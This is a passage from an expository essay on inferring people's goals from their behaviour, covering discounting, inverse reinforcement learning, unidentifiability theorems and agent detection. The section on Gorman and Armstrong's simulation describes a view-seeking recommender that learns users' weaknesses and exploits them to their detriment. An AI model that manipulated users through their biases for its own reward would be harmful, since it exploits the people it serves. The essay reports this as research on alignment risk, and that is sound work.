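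Suppose they are equally likely to have mushroom and be offered anchovy, or to have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. One of them vetoes each change, so John gets 1.5 on average and David gets 2. If John promises to accept the first change and David promises to accept the second, their averages rise to 2 and 2.5. If one offer is more common, they can randomize who gives way so that neither loses on average. The promises complete the pair's preferences, and the essay argues that any agent with similar gaps in its preferences has a similar incentive to fill them.

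The essay presents this as a sketch and lists several weaknesses. The argument assumes that John and David expect the same offers, and that they look ahead when they make the promises but not when they trade. Even if the argument works, it shows that agents have a reason to fill their gaps, not that they have already done so. The case against cyclic preferences is strong, but neither side has shown that every capable agent must maximise a single utility function.

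An observer can easily mistake a gap in someone's preferences for noise. Suppose someone forced to choose between the egg and the album takes the egg half the time. An observer who assumes noisy rationality, with β = 1 per dollar, infers that the two are worth the same to the person, and predicts that adding $5 to the egg will make the person take it 99 percent of the time. But a person with a gap may still take it half the time. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes the data that developers use to align AI systems on these grounds, since people generally can't answer that two options are incomparable. Forced answers can make a fully rational person look only partly rational. One alternative is to represent the person's goal by a family of utility functions, as *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation*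 does for its agents. John and David's pizza preferences, for example, require two utility functions.

### Preferences that reverse as a reward approaches

The academic and the owner of the egg have fixed preferences, but many people's preferences change just because time passes. A prominent model of this is *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of a reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. Suppose k = 1, and a person can choose between a reward of 10 units at some point and a reward of 15 units one step later.

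| Steps until the smaller reward | Value of the 10 | Value of the 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10/4 = 2.5 | 15/5 = 3 |
| 2 | 10/3 = 3.3 | 15/4 = 3.75 |
| 1 | 10/2 = 5 | 15/3 = 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 15/2 = 7.5 |

From three steps away, the person prefers to wait for the 15, but they take the 10 when it is available immediately. This reversal wouldn't happen if every step reduced the value of a reward by the same percentage, because the ratio between the two values would never change. A trader can also make money from the reversal. Three steps ahead, the person would pay a little to exchange the 10 for the 15, and at the last moment they would pay again to exchange it back.

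How the person responds to the reversal depends on whether they expect it. A *naive* person assumes their later self will weigh the rewards as they do now, while a *sophisticated* person correctly predicts the change. Suppose a donut worth 10 is four steps away, and a vegetarian cafe meal worth 15 is five steps away on a road that passes the donut shop. A detour to the cafe avoids the shop but takes six steps.

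| | Expected to eat on the short road | Value of the short road | Value of the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | The meal | 15/6 = 2.5 | 15/7 = 2.1 |
| Sophisticated | The donut | 10/5 = 2 | 15/7 = 2.1 |

The naive person and the sophisticated person have the same utilities and the same impatience, but the naive one takes the short road and ends up with a donut, while the sophisticated one takes the detour and gets the meal. Without the detour, the sophisticated person would expect to end up with a donut and might go straight to the nearest donut shop, just like someone who preferred donuts. To infer people's utilities, an observer therefore also has to infer what they believe about their own future choices.

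### Inferring goals, beliefs and temptation together

Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman turned this into a method of inference in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They first wrote a program that generates behaviour from a person's utilities, beliefs and weaknesses, and then used Bayes' rule to reason from behaviour back to its causes. The simulated person is noisily rational, but the expected utility now includes the discount:

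EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

Here s is the current state, a is an action, and d is how far ahead the person is looking, which is always 0 when they are about to act. The second term is the expected value of what follows, where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the person expects to take there. The naive and sophisticated versions differ only in how the person predicts a′. A naive person applies the choice formula with a delay of d + 1, as if their later self will still discount rewards by their distance from today. A sophisticated person applies it with a delay of 0, which is the delay they will actually have when they choose a′.

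The person may also be wrong about the world, for instance about which restaurants are open. The program represents these beliefs as probabilities, which the person updates on what they see. A complete hypothesis therefore has five parts: the utilities U, the initial beliefs p, the type Y (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), the impatience k and the noise setting β. After a sequence of actions,

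P(U, p, Y, k, β | actions) ∝ P(actions | U, p, Y, k, β) · P(U, p, Y, k, β)

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman gave each part a uniform prior over a limited range, divided the ranges into a grid, and had a computer go through the combinations.

The test cases use a small map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two identical donut shops. In one case, Alice heads toward the cafe but stops on the way at the farther donut shop. Someone who only wanted a donut would have gone to the nearer shop, and someone who only wanted the cafe would have walked on. The method infers that either Alice's choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the cafe, but not by too much.

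Learning more about someone's impatience also narrows down their utilities. In the earlier example, a naive person sets out for a meal worth L only if it looks better than the donut from the start, so L/6 > 10/5 and L must be above 12. They give in at the shop only if L/2 is below 10, so L must also be below 20. Both limits depend on k. If k is 0.25, L must lie between 11.25 and 12.5, and if k is 3, it can be anywhere from about 12.3 to 40. If k is zero, no value of L fits.

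Beth takes a longer route and reaches the cafe without passing the farther donut shop. She may be sophisticated and avoiding temptation. If the noodle shop on her route is closed, she may also have been heading there without knowing it was closed. In that case, her walk suggests that she likes noodles and that the cafe was only her second choice. If she knew the noodle shop was closed, her walk is no evidence of whether she likes noodles. The method keeps all these explanations and gives each a probability.

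In a third case, one person takes three walks, ending at a donut shop twice and at the cafe once. A method that allows only for noise infers that the person prefers donuts. The new method gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the cafe, because temptation can explain the donut shop visits and the person reached the cafe by a detour that avoided temptation.

### What people infer from the same walks

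Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman checked these conclusions against people's judgements in three experiments. In the first, 120 participants saw Alice's or Beth's walk after two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the cafe, and then rated several explanations for it. The highest-rated explanation for Alice's walk was that she gave in to temptation, and for Beth's that she avoided it.

In the second experiment, participants saw no earlier walks and weren't told what the walker knew. Thirty-one people wrote explanations of Alice's walk, and 40 wrote explanations of Beth's. False beliefs and simple preferences now ranked above temptation for both the participants and the model, and the top three explanations in each case were the same for both. Temptation fits these walks only if the utilities fall in a narrow range, so it is a less likely explanation without earlier evidence.

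In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks and judged what the person preferred. The cafe got 27 of their answers (54 percent), close to the model's 0.59. This is weaker support for the model than it looks, because 27 is only two more than half. The result still counts against the idea that people take the most frequent choice to be the preferred one, since almost everyone would then have answered "donuts".

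The experiments compare the model with human judgement because the walkers are invented and have no real preferences to compare it with. People may share the model's mistakes. The paper recognises this and calls for other ways to evaluate such methods and for tests in more realistic settings.

The model also keeps the person's type and impatience fixed, but people may become less naive with practice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study observers who infer a reward function by watching someone still learning to act well. They model the learner either as someone whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero or as someone whose choices approach noisy rationality over time. In each case, they prove guarantees for some inference methods and show that other guarantees are impossible.

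### Reading a world model from behaviour

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman inferred beliefs from a short list of possibilities, such as whether a shop was open. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues showed that the behaviour of a sufficiently capable agent can reveal how its whole environment works. Their method is to give the agent carefully chosen goals and watch what it does first.

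Suppose an experimenter wants to know how often a robot slips when it steps along an icy edge. The experimenter asks it either to press the left button and then slip at most k times in ten steps, or to press the right button and then slip more than k times. The robot's first press shows which option it treats as more likely to succeed. If the true chance of slipping is 0.3, the probability of at most two slips is 0.38 and of at most three is 0.65. A capable robot therefore presses right when k = 2 and left when k = 3, which suggests a chance of about three in ten.

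Richens and colleagues proved that this works for every transition in the environment, with an error of at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where p is the true probability of the transition, n is the longest sequence of subgoals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. For p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.23 when n = 10 and at most 0.07 when n = 100. An agent that only tries to bring about the right next state is an exception. Richens and colleagues constructed one whose choices are optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so its behaviour reveals nothing about them.

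They also trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply to them. The method still recovered the environment with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe. The extension requires partly random agents to have a failure rate below one half, and the estimates from their behaviour are less accurate.

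These theorems assume that the agent is separate from its environment, and that the environment is finite and follows fixed rules. The method recovers the true environment rather than the agent's beliefs about it. The two match for an agent that succeeds at nearly everything, but someone who is wrong about the ice will fail at some of the goals. Richens and colleagues point out that if we instead assume the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own world model, the same method recovers that model, including its mistakes.

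The method requires the experimenter to know the agent's goal, whereas inverse reinforcement learning requires a known world model. An observer who knows neither could first offer a person known rewards for various tasks to learn what they believe, then use those beliefs to interpret choices whose goals are unknown. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on what an agent guided by a world model might do in new environments, and these bounds limit how well anyone can predict the agent from its past behaviour alone.

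### False beliefs about a robot's world

People who train a robot by giving it feedback may also be wrong about its surroundings. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, ran a randomised experiment with 211 participants, mostly undergraduates, to test whether such beliefs affect feedback. Participants helped an elf called Elfie plan a route to a cookie across a grid full of holes. Pictures showed the ground as either dry grass or ice. Half the participants then read that the ground was stable, and the other half read that it was slippery and that Elfie could slide into a hole from a neighbouring tile. The goal was always to reach the cookie without falling in.

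Participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a path beside the holes, then gave three kinds of feedback. They chose between two routes, corrected a route by dragging parts of it, and blocked Elfie's plan with obstacles so that she had to find another way. They never saw Elfie carry out a plan, so they saw nothing that could correct their beliefs. Shaheen and colleagues scored the feedback by how closely it matched the best routes for slippery ground rather than those for stable ground. The table shows the effect of the "slippery" message compared with the "stable" one, in standard deviations.

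| | Grass pictures | Ice pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in rated risk | 1.33 | 0.92 |
| Extra caution in feedback per unit of rated risk | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Extra caution by way of rated risk (95% interval) | 0.59 (0.29 to 0.92) | 0.33 (0.15 to 0.55) |
| Extra caution by other routes | 0.48 | 0.66 |

The third row is the product of the first two. Changed beliefs about slipping account for a little over half of the message's total effect with grass and a third of it with ice. The rest may reflect beliefs that a single rating didn't capture, or participants doing what they thought they were being asked to do. Shaheen and colleagues tried to prevent the latter by describing the ground without recommending a route.

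The experiment is good evidence that the message changed the feedback, because the experimenters chose at random which participants received it. The evidence that beliefs were the reason is less direct, because the experimenters didn't assign the risk ratings. They found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, which suggests that switching from comparisons to corrections won't remove the problem, although they could have missed small differences. They didn't train a robot on the feedback, so the experiment doesn't measure how wrong the learned goal would be.

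The rewards used to compute the best routes subtract 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall. On slippery ground, the chance of slipping beside a hole is one in three. Someone who believes the ground is slippery therefore expects to lose about 33 points by taking a step beside a hole, so a detour of six extra steps is much better. A robot that knows the ground is stable, and assumes that the person knows it too, sees the detour as a waste of six points. With β = 1, it would expect the person to choose the detour only about once in 400 times. If the robot considers other goals, it will probably conclude that the person likes long walks or dislikes edges.

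Even if the robot considers false beliefs, it can't tell from the detour alone whether a person has one, because a dislike of edges predicts the same detour. Asking the person how likely Elfie is to slip, as the experiment did, helps distinguish the two. The difference matters because only the person with a false belief would want the short route if they knew the facts. Watching the robot take the short route might also correct the belief, but Shaheen and colleagues warn that a cautious person may never let it try.

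## What behaviour alone cannot reveal about goals

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman could infer preferences from a walk because they had first written down the errors a walker might make. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that without such a list or other assumptions, an observer cannot work out both people's goals and their errors, even with complete knowledge of their behaviour.

### Every goal fits every policy

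They model a person as a reward function and a *planner*. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p turns that reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, bias and carelessness. A pair (p, R) explains a policy π if p(R) = π. They prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p for which (p, R) explains π. To prove this, let p be the planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π.

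A goal is *identifiable* if unlimited behavioural data would single it out. Without assumptions about the planner, then, no goal is identifiable.

Suppose a walker looks out of the window each morning, takes an umbrella if it is raining and leaves it at home if it is dry. The first row of the table explains this with the rain-averse utilities from the earlier umbrella example, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The other rows explain it equally well.

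| Explanation | Rain: take | Rain: leave | Dry: take | Dry: leave | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | Picks the best action |
| Wants nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Follows this policy whatever the reward |
| Wants to do exactly this | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Hates doing exactly this | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |
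| Sensible, reversed | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Picks the worst action |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle explanations *degenerate*. The walker in the last row loves getting wet and reliably fails to manage it.

All five explanations make the same predictions, but they imply different ways to help. A machine that packed for the walker would copy the walker's habits if it accepted the first or third row. If it accepted either of the last two, it would leave the umbrella behind on rainy days and pack it on dry ones. If the walker wanted nothing, it wouldn't matter what the machine did.

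Watching the walker in more situations doesn't help, because any reward function, paired with a suitable planner, fits the walker's behaviour in all of them. It would help if the walker were perfectly rational, since two goals that lead to the same choice in one setting usually lead to different choices in another.

The possible cost of a wrong guess, measured as regret under the person's true reward function, is large. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for learners with a corrupted reward signal:

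max(R) Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max(π′, R) Reg(π′, R)

Whatever policy π a machine follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret any policy could have. This is because the best policy for a reward function is the worst for its negative. A policy's regrets under the two therefore add up to the gap in reward between the best and worst policies, so one of them must be at least half of that gap. If a machine chooses one of two actions for the walker, the gap can be as large as 2. Always taking the umbrella has a worst-case regret of 2, while tossing a fair coin lowers it to 1, which no other method can improve on.

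The bound doesn't show that such losses are likely. Anyone with good reason to believe that people rarely pursue the opposite of what they want can expect to do much better, but that reason can't come from behaviour alone.

### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

We can usually get around results like this one by preferring simple hypotheses. No observation so far rules out that the sun will fail to rise tomorrow, but a rule with an exception for tomorrow is longer than a rule without one. One might expect the same preference to eliminate the bizarre explanations of the walker.

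Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces something in a given programming language. Their argument has four steps:

1. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy. So no pair that explains the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few extra instructions turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs, for example "ignore the reward and do this".
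3. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations.
4. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward function also takes only a few instructions, and so does reversing them back. The sensible explanation and its opposite are therefore about equally simple.

Suppose each of these conversions adds at most 10 bits, and the sensible pair needs 1,000 bits more than the policy. If each extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior probability, "wants nothing" starts out at least 2⁹⁹⁰ times as probable as the sensible explanation. The prior probabilities of the sensible explanation and its reverse differ by at most a factor of about a thousand, and the details of the language determine which is more probable.

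These four steps prove the result for any language in which the conversions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann argue less formally that the conversions are short in reasonable languages, since picking the action with the highest reward takes little more than a loop and a comparison. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation of a real person is much more complex than the person's policy.

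Three observations support the conjecture. First, biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation has to include the size of the effect for each person. Second, judgements about what counts as a mistake vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently in a 1984 study, and in a 1974 study some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. A decomposition into goal and error therefore contains information about whoever made it that is not in the policy. Third, people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without success. This last point is weak evidence, but the argument does not depend on the conjecture. If the conjecture is false,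 the sensible explanation is only as simple as the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity still won't pick it out.

The choice of programming language is a more serious complication. A language can be designed so that the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair and everything else takes millions of characters, which makes the sensible pair the simplest. Program lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. In ordinary prediction, enough data outweighs it. Here the observer already has all the behavioural data there could be, so no further data can outweigh it. Someone who picks a language because it favours the sensible pair is therefore making an assumption about human goals.

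Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. Counting running time as well as length leaves "wants nothing" as simple as before, since its planner only has to run the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But one could then explain half of the situations by "wants nothing" and the other half by "wants to do exactly this", which spreads the complexity over both parts. (Vanessa Kosoy's method for finding goals in a physical model also favours simple goals, but weighs simplicity against how well the agent achieves them.)

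### Coherent preferences that fit different beliefs

The planner theorem allows for any kind of irrationality, so it might seem that a perfectly coherent person would be easy to read. In Jeffrey's framework, where acts and outcomes are both propositions, even such a person's preferences can fit several combinations of belief and desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the transformation that leads from one combination to another. Set the utility of what is certainly true to zero and choose a number λ. Every proposition A then gets a new probability and utility:

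P′(A) = P(A) · (1 + λU(A))

U′(A) = U(A) / (1 + λU(A))

(The Encyclopedia also multiplies the new utilities by 1 + λ, which only changes the unit.) Suppose someone is waiting to hear about a job, and λ = 0.5.

| | Probability | Utility | New probability | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the job | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| Does not get it | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

On the first description, this person thinks the chances are even and cares as much about one result as the other. On the second, the person is confident of success but dreads failure three times as much as they would enjoy success. Both descriptions give the same ranking of every proposition, because U′ rises whenever U does. An observer who knew the person's complete ranking still couldn't tell which description was right. Similarly, when people guided Elfie around the holes, fear of slipping and dislike of edges led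 to the same detour.

λ must keep all the new probabilities positive. If utilities run from −1 to 1, λ can be anything between −1 and 1. This range narrows as the best and worst possibilities become more extreme, and it leaves only λ = 0 only if utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit. The probabilities are then unique, and the utilities are fixed except for their unit. If utilities have a lower limit but no upper limit, some of the ambiguity remains.

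Savage avoided the problem by assuming that people have preferences about every conceivable bet. Broome (1990) points out in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* that some of these bets are causally impossible, such as one in which a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather. Jeffrey asks people only to rank propositions given their actual beliefs about how the world works. This is more realistic, but it gives the observer less information.

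For an embedded agent, the ambiguity extends even to whether it treats its own choices as evidence about the world. The forum post *probability is real and value is complex* describes a fork in a road. In one possible world, the left path leads to a golden city (+1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In the other, the right path leads to a pleasant village (+0.5) and the left path to a swamp (−0.5). The traveller thinks all four combinations of world and path are equally likely, so taking a path gives no evidence about which world this is. With λ = −0.5, a second traveller has the same preferences but gives the golden city's world a probability of 29 percent after going left and 67 percent after going right. Both travellers go left, though only the second treats the choice as evidence about the world.

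The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* suggests that this ambiguity may be one of the main reasons economists have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory, since they traditionally accept only what preferences can establish. The philosopher James Joyce thinks the theory is right to allow the ambiguity, because reasonable conditions on preferences shouldn't be enough to determine a person's beliefs. He also showed how to remove it by adding the person's judgements about which propositions are more likely than others. An observer could ask for these judgements, but would have to assume that the answers are sincere.

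### How wrong the assumed planner may be

Most observers avoid the planner theorem by assuming a particular planner, such as noisy rationality, but the assumption will be at least slightly wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) work out how wrong it can be before the inferred reward function is misleading. Their observer has unlimited data and picks a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour if the assumed planner were correct. They ask whether this reward function has the same best policies as the true one, and whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

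An observer who assumes a person is perfectly rational has no guarantee of identifying the best policies or ranking all policies correctly if that assumption is wrong in any way. Assuming noisy rationality is safer. The observer will then identify the best policies as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. But the observer will rank all policies correctly only if their sole mistake is the value of β, which sets how strongly the person favours better actions.

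Suppose a walker in the rain takes an umbrella 60 percent of the time, nothing 30 percent and a raincoat 10 percent, because the raincoat is easy to forget. The walker likes the umbrella best and going without protection least. An observer who infers preferences from these frequencies will correctly conclude that the umbrella is best, but wrongly conclude that the walker would rather have nothing than a raincoat. If the umbrella breaks, a machine that relies on this inference will send the walker out without protection.

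Errors about how much a person discounts the future, or about how actions change the world, are worse, because none of the standard planners then guarantees even the right best policies. Suppose someone can take a prize of 8 now or wait one step for a prize of 10, and multiplies rewards one step away by 0.9. Waiting is worth 9, which is 1 more than taking the prize now. An observer who thinks the multiplier is 0.5 could explain that difference of 1 with rewards of 0 for taking the prize now, 10 for the act of waiting and −18 for what comes next, since 10 − 0.5 × 18 = 1. With the true multiplier, those rewards would make waiting worth 10 − 0.9 × 18 = −6.2. A machine that later learned the correct multiplier but kept these rewards would advise against waiting.

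An observer with the right multiplier still can't identify the rewards. Values of 0 for taking the prize, 10 for waiting and −10 for the later prize also fit, because 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. The mistake is harmless in the original situation, where every set of rewards that fits makes waiting better by 1, but it can matter in a new one. If the later prize now arrives only half the time, waiting is worth 4.5, less than the 8 available at once. Under the mistaken rewards, waiting is worth 5.5 and taking the prize is worth 0, so the observer would wrongly recommend waiting. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found the same pattern in general. When the observer correctly assumes a standard planner, the ambiguity is harmless in the environment where the observer learned the rewards, but good advice isn't guaranteed in other environments.

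The 2023 theorems count any difference in the best policies as a failure, so they don't show whether small errors lead only to small failures. The 2024 paper measures the distance between reward functions and shows that even small errors about discounting or the environment can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. These large errors are not inevitable. For instance, if an observer knows that the person cares about only one event, the discount rate may not affect which policies are best.

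### A gym membership with two explanations

People probably discount hyperbolically. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) shows that an observer who knows this, and knows exactly how impatient someone is, still lacks enough information to infer what the person wants. In the paper's example, a person can buy a gym membership (−1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30), and can go home for 0 before buying or before exercising. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, but once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. A naive person therefore buys the membership and then goes home without exercising.

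Now consider someone who enjoys buying the membership (1), slightly dislikes exercise (−1) and gets nothing from it afterwards. If this person is also naive with k = 1, buying is again better than going home by 1, and exercising is again worse than not exercising by 1. The two people behave identically, even in how often they make random mistakes. Suppose an adviser wants to help them act as they would with consistent discounting, multiplying rewards by 0.9 for each step. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11 to the first person and −1 to the second. The adviser should urge only the first to exercise, but can't tell from their behaviour which person is which.

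Skalse and Abate proved that this kind of ambiguity arises in nearly every environment whose episodes end after a limited number of steps. For any reward function, there is another that produces the same behaviour but has different best policies under consistent discounting, unless the two ways of discounting agree about the first step. This holds for naive people, sophisticated people and people who stick to their original plan.

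The theorem is narrower than the planner theorem because it concerns behaviour in a single environment. If the gym paid people to exercise, or if the benefits came earlier or later, the two people would start to behave differently from each other. But an observer who learned both reward functions exactly would still have to decide whether to side with the person who bought the membership or the one who went home, and no experiment on the person's behaviour can settle that.

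### Assumptions about what people want

To infer goals, an observer also needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, an assumption about goals or planners that observation can't supply. If the observer assumes only that the walker would rather have an umbrella than not when it rains, they can reject three of the four rival explanations in the first table. "Wants to do exactly this" survives, but it implies that taking an umbrella in the rain is as good as walking hands-free on a dry day. An observer who also assumes that dry days are better can reject it.

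People constantly make such assumptions about each other and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share these assumptions, because behaviour alone would never have led everyone to the same interpretation. Agreement makes the assumptions usable but doesn't show that they are right. The studies of Americans and Indians also suggest that they vary from place to place.

In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) give examples of the assumptions an AI would need to infer people's goals from their behaviour. Some seem too obvious to state, such as that a red-faced person shouting insults is probably angry. Others are contestable, such as that moral values take priority over tastes, or that an AI should disregard a person's unconscious prejudices. They think a complete list would be far too long to write by hand,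 so developers would have to add assumptions by trial and error, using a system that has not yet learned what people want.

### Evidence from speech and from inside the head

Asking people what they want does not solve the problem, because speaking is also behaviour. A planner that can fit any reward function to a person's actions can also fit it to their words. The last walker in the table might sincerely say "I hate getting wet" and be wrong every time. Speech becomes evidence about goals once we assume that people mostly know what they want and say so. This assumption is reasonable but not safe in every domain. Gorman and Armstrong note that Netflix began with people's ratings of films but found that what they watched was more useful for its business.

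How a person reaches a decision provides information about their goals that behaviour does not. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that only a pair of tens could beat. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, so the better hand takes the money. She may want to win, and have worked out from the cards that Bob is unlikely to hold the tens. Or she may be in love with Bob and want to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence to mean that he holds them. Calling makes sense under either reward function, even though the two are exact opposites.

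If Alice were a program, reading her code could settle the matter. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if the estimate was above one half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's manner and call if the estimate was below one half. But the reader would have to know that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance. Nothing in a human brain is labelled, so a scientist would first have to work out which patterns of activity represent what. Knowledge of the brain would rule out many planners, including most of the degenerate ones, since a brain that weighs up rain and wet clothes is not following a fixed list of actions. But the scientist would still need assumptions about which of the brain's processes express a goal and which are errors.

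### Learning the errors, or keeping several goals

Another approach is to learn the planner from data. Researchers can use tasks with known rewards to learn which errors people tend to make, just as they can use them to learn what people believe. This is consistent with the planner theorem, because the known rewards are information that behaviour alone doesn't provide. The method also assumes that people make the same kinds of error when their goals are unknown, and that the stated reward is what they were actually pursuing. In their 2024 survey of earlier work, Skalse and Abate mention that Rohin Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps in 2019, and met significant practical difficulties. They also cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which wrong planners led to large errors about rewards, but more accurate planners led to smaller ones.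 An imperfect model of bias can therefore be useful, even though the theorems offer no general guarantee.

An observer can also keep every goal that fits the behaviour instead of looking for a single one. This avoids false certainty, but its usefulness depends on which goals remain. Without any assumptions, the set contains every reward function and its opposite, and a machine that has to allow for all of them can't beat the bound that applied to the coin toss. With a correct planner and a familiar environment, the same policies may be best under all the remaining goals, so the machine doesn't need to choose between them. The two gym members fall between these cases. An adviser who keeps both explanations at least knows to ask whether they would feel any better after exercising.

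### Why knowing people's errors can be dangerous

Knowledge of human error has a further drawback, which is that an AI with other aims can exploit it. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a system that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day and earns a reward whenever the user watches to the end. Five numbers describe how well a video suits the user's preferences, and five describe how well its tricks, such as cliffhangers, suit the user's weaknesses. The probability that the user watches to the end is

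exp(−d² − e²)

where d is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and e is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. The benefit to the user is 10 − 100d², compared with 0 for doing something else. So the tricks help to hold the user's attention but are worth nothing to them.

| | Videos watched to the end | Average benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks views, knows preferences and weaknesses | 77% | about −2.4 |
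| Picks what suits the user best | 46% | about +3 |

Gorman and Armstrong also tested view-seeking systems that began with partial information. The one given only the user's preferences did the least harm, because its only strategy for getting views was to offer suitable videos. It did more harm as it learned the user's weaknesses. The one given only the weaknesses began by exploiting them as much as it could, and became less harmful as it learned what the user liked. Both systems were equally good at getting views.

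The designers built much of this result into the simulation by giving the systems a goal that differs from the user's and making the tricks worthless to the user. The simulation shows that the order of learning matters when a system's goal is not yet right, as is usually the case while it is still learning what people want, but it doesn't show how much harm real recommendation systems do. Gorman and Armstrong therefore advise against teaching an AI about human biases first and then letting it deduce people's values from their behaviour. This advice is hard to follow, because an AI that knows nothing about human error can't learn values from behaviour unless someone supplies assumptions about the values themselves.

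## Finding an agent and its goal in a physical model

Goal inference usually starts from a list of someone's actions. An observer watching the walker already knows which part of the world is the walker, what the walker can see, and which movements count as choices. A complete physical description of the street wouldn't include this information. It would give the position of every particle in the walker, the umbrella and the pavement, all governed by the same laws. An observer starting from that description would have to find the agent before inferring its goal.

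Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, so this observer also needs assumptions that can't be inferred from behaviour. Most researchers who have tried to find agents this way assume that a real goal is short to describe and hard to achieve by accident.

### Goals for patterns in a cellular automaton

Oesterheld replaces physics with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each have one of a few states, with a fixed rule that turns the whole grid into its successor. A *structure* is any pattern of states on a finite set of cells. Nothing marks some structures as agents, so every structure gets a probability distribution over utility functions, which rate whole histories of the grid:

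P(u | s) = P(s | u) · P(u) / P(s)

Here s means that the structure exists at a particular time. The prior P(u) is higher for utility functions with shorter descriptions. P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have put this structure there. Oesterheld introduces this imaginary chooser because Bayes' rule requires some process that could have produced the data.

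Suppose a small region has 16 possible structures. Eight of them keep a certain cell lit, and two of those eight also keep its neighbours lit. A chooser who wants only the one cell lit picks each of the eight with probability 1/8, while a chooser who wants its neighbours lit too picks each of the two with probability 1/2. Finding one of those two structures therefore favours the more demanding goal by four to one. If that goal takes two more bits to describe, its prior is a quarter as large, and the two goals end up equally probable. By the same reasoning, an object that increases disorder probably doesn't have that as its goal, because disorder nearly always increases whatever objects are there.

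Oesterheld leaves open both priors and the theory of rational choice that P(s | u) requires, and describes the result as a first step that nobody can apply yet. The aim was to define preference utilitarianism, the view that one should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, by adding up the probable utilities of all structures at all times. A stone should add nothing to this sum, since its most probable utility functions should be ones that rate every history the same. But the sum may be infinite, and doubling a structure's utility function doubles its influence without changing its preferences.

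### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask a more limited question. They assume that someone has already picked out a system with inputs and outputs, and they calculate the probability that it is an agent. A *device* explanation says directly which output follows each input. An *agent* explanation names a goal and derives the outputs from it. With equal priors,

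P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Examples from the philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrate the idea. He held that we may treat something as having beliefs and desires when this helps us predict it. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, but Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when it is cold" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally short. The network that chose moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

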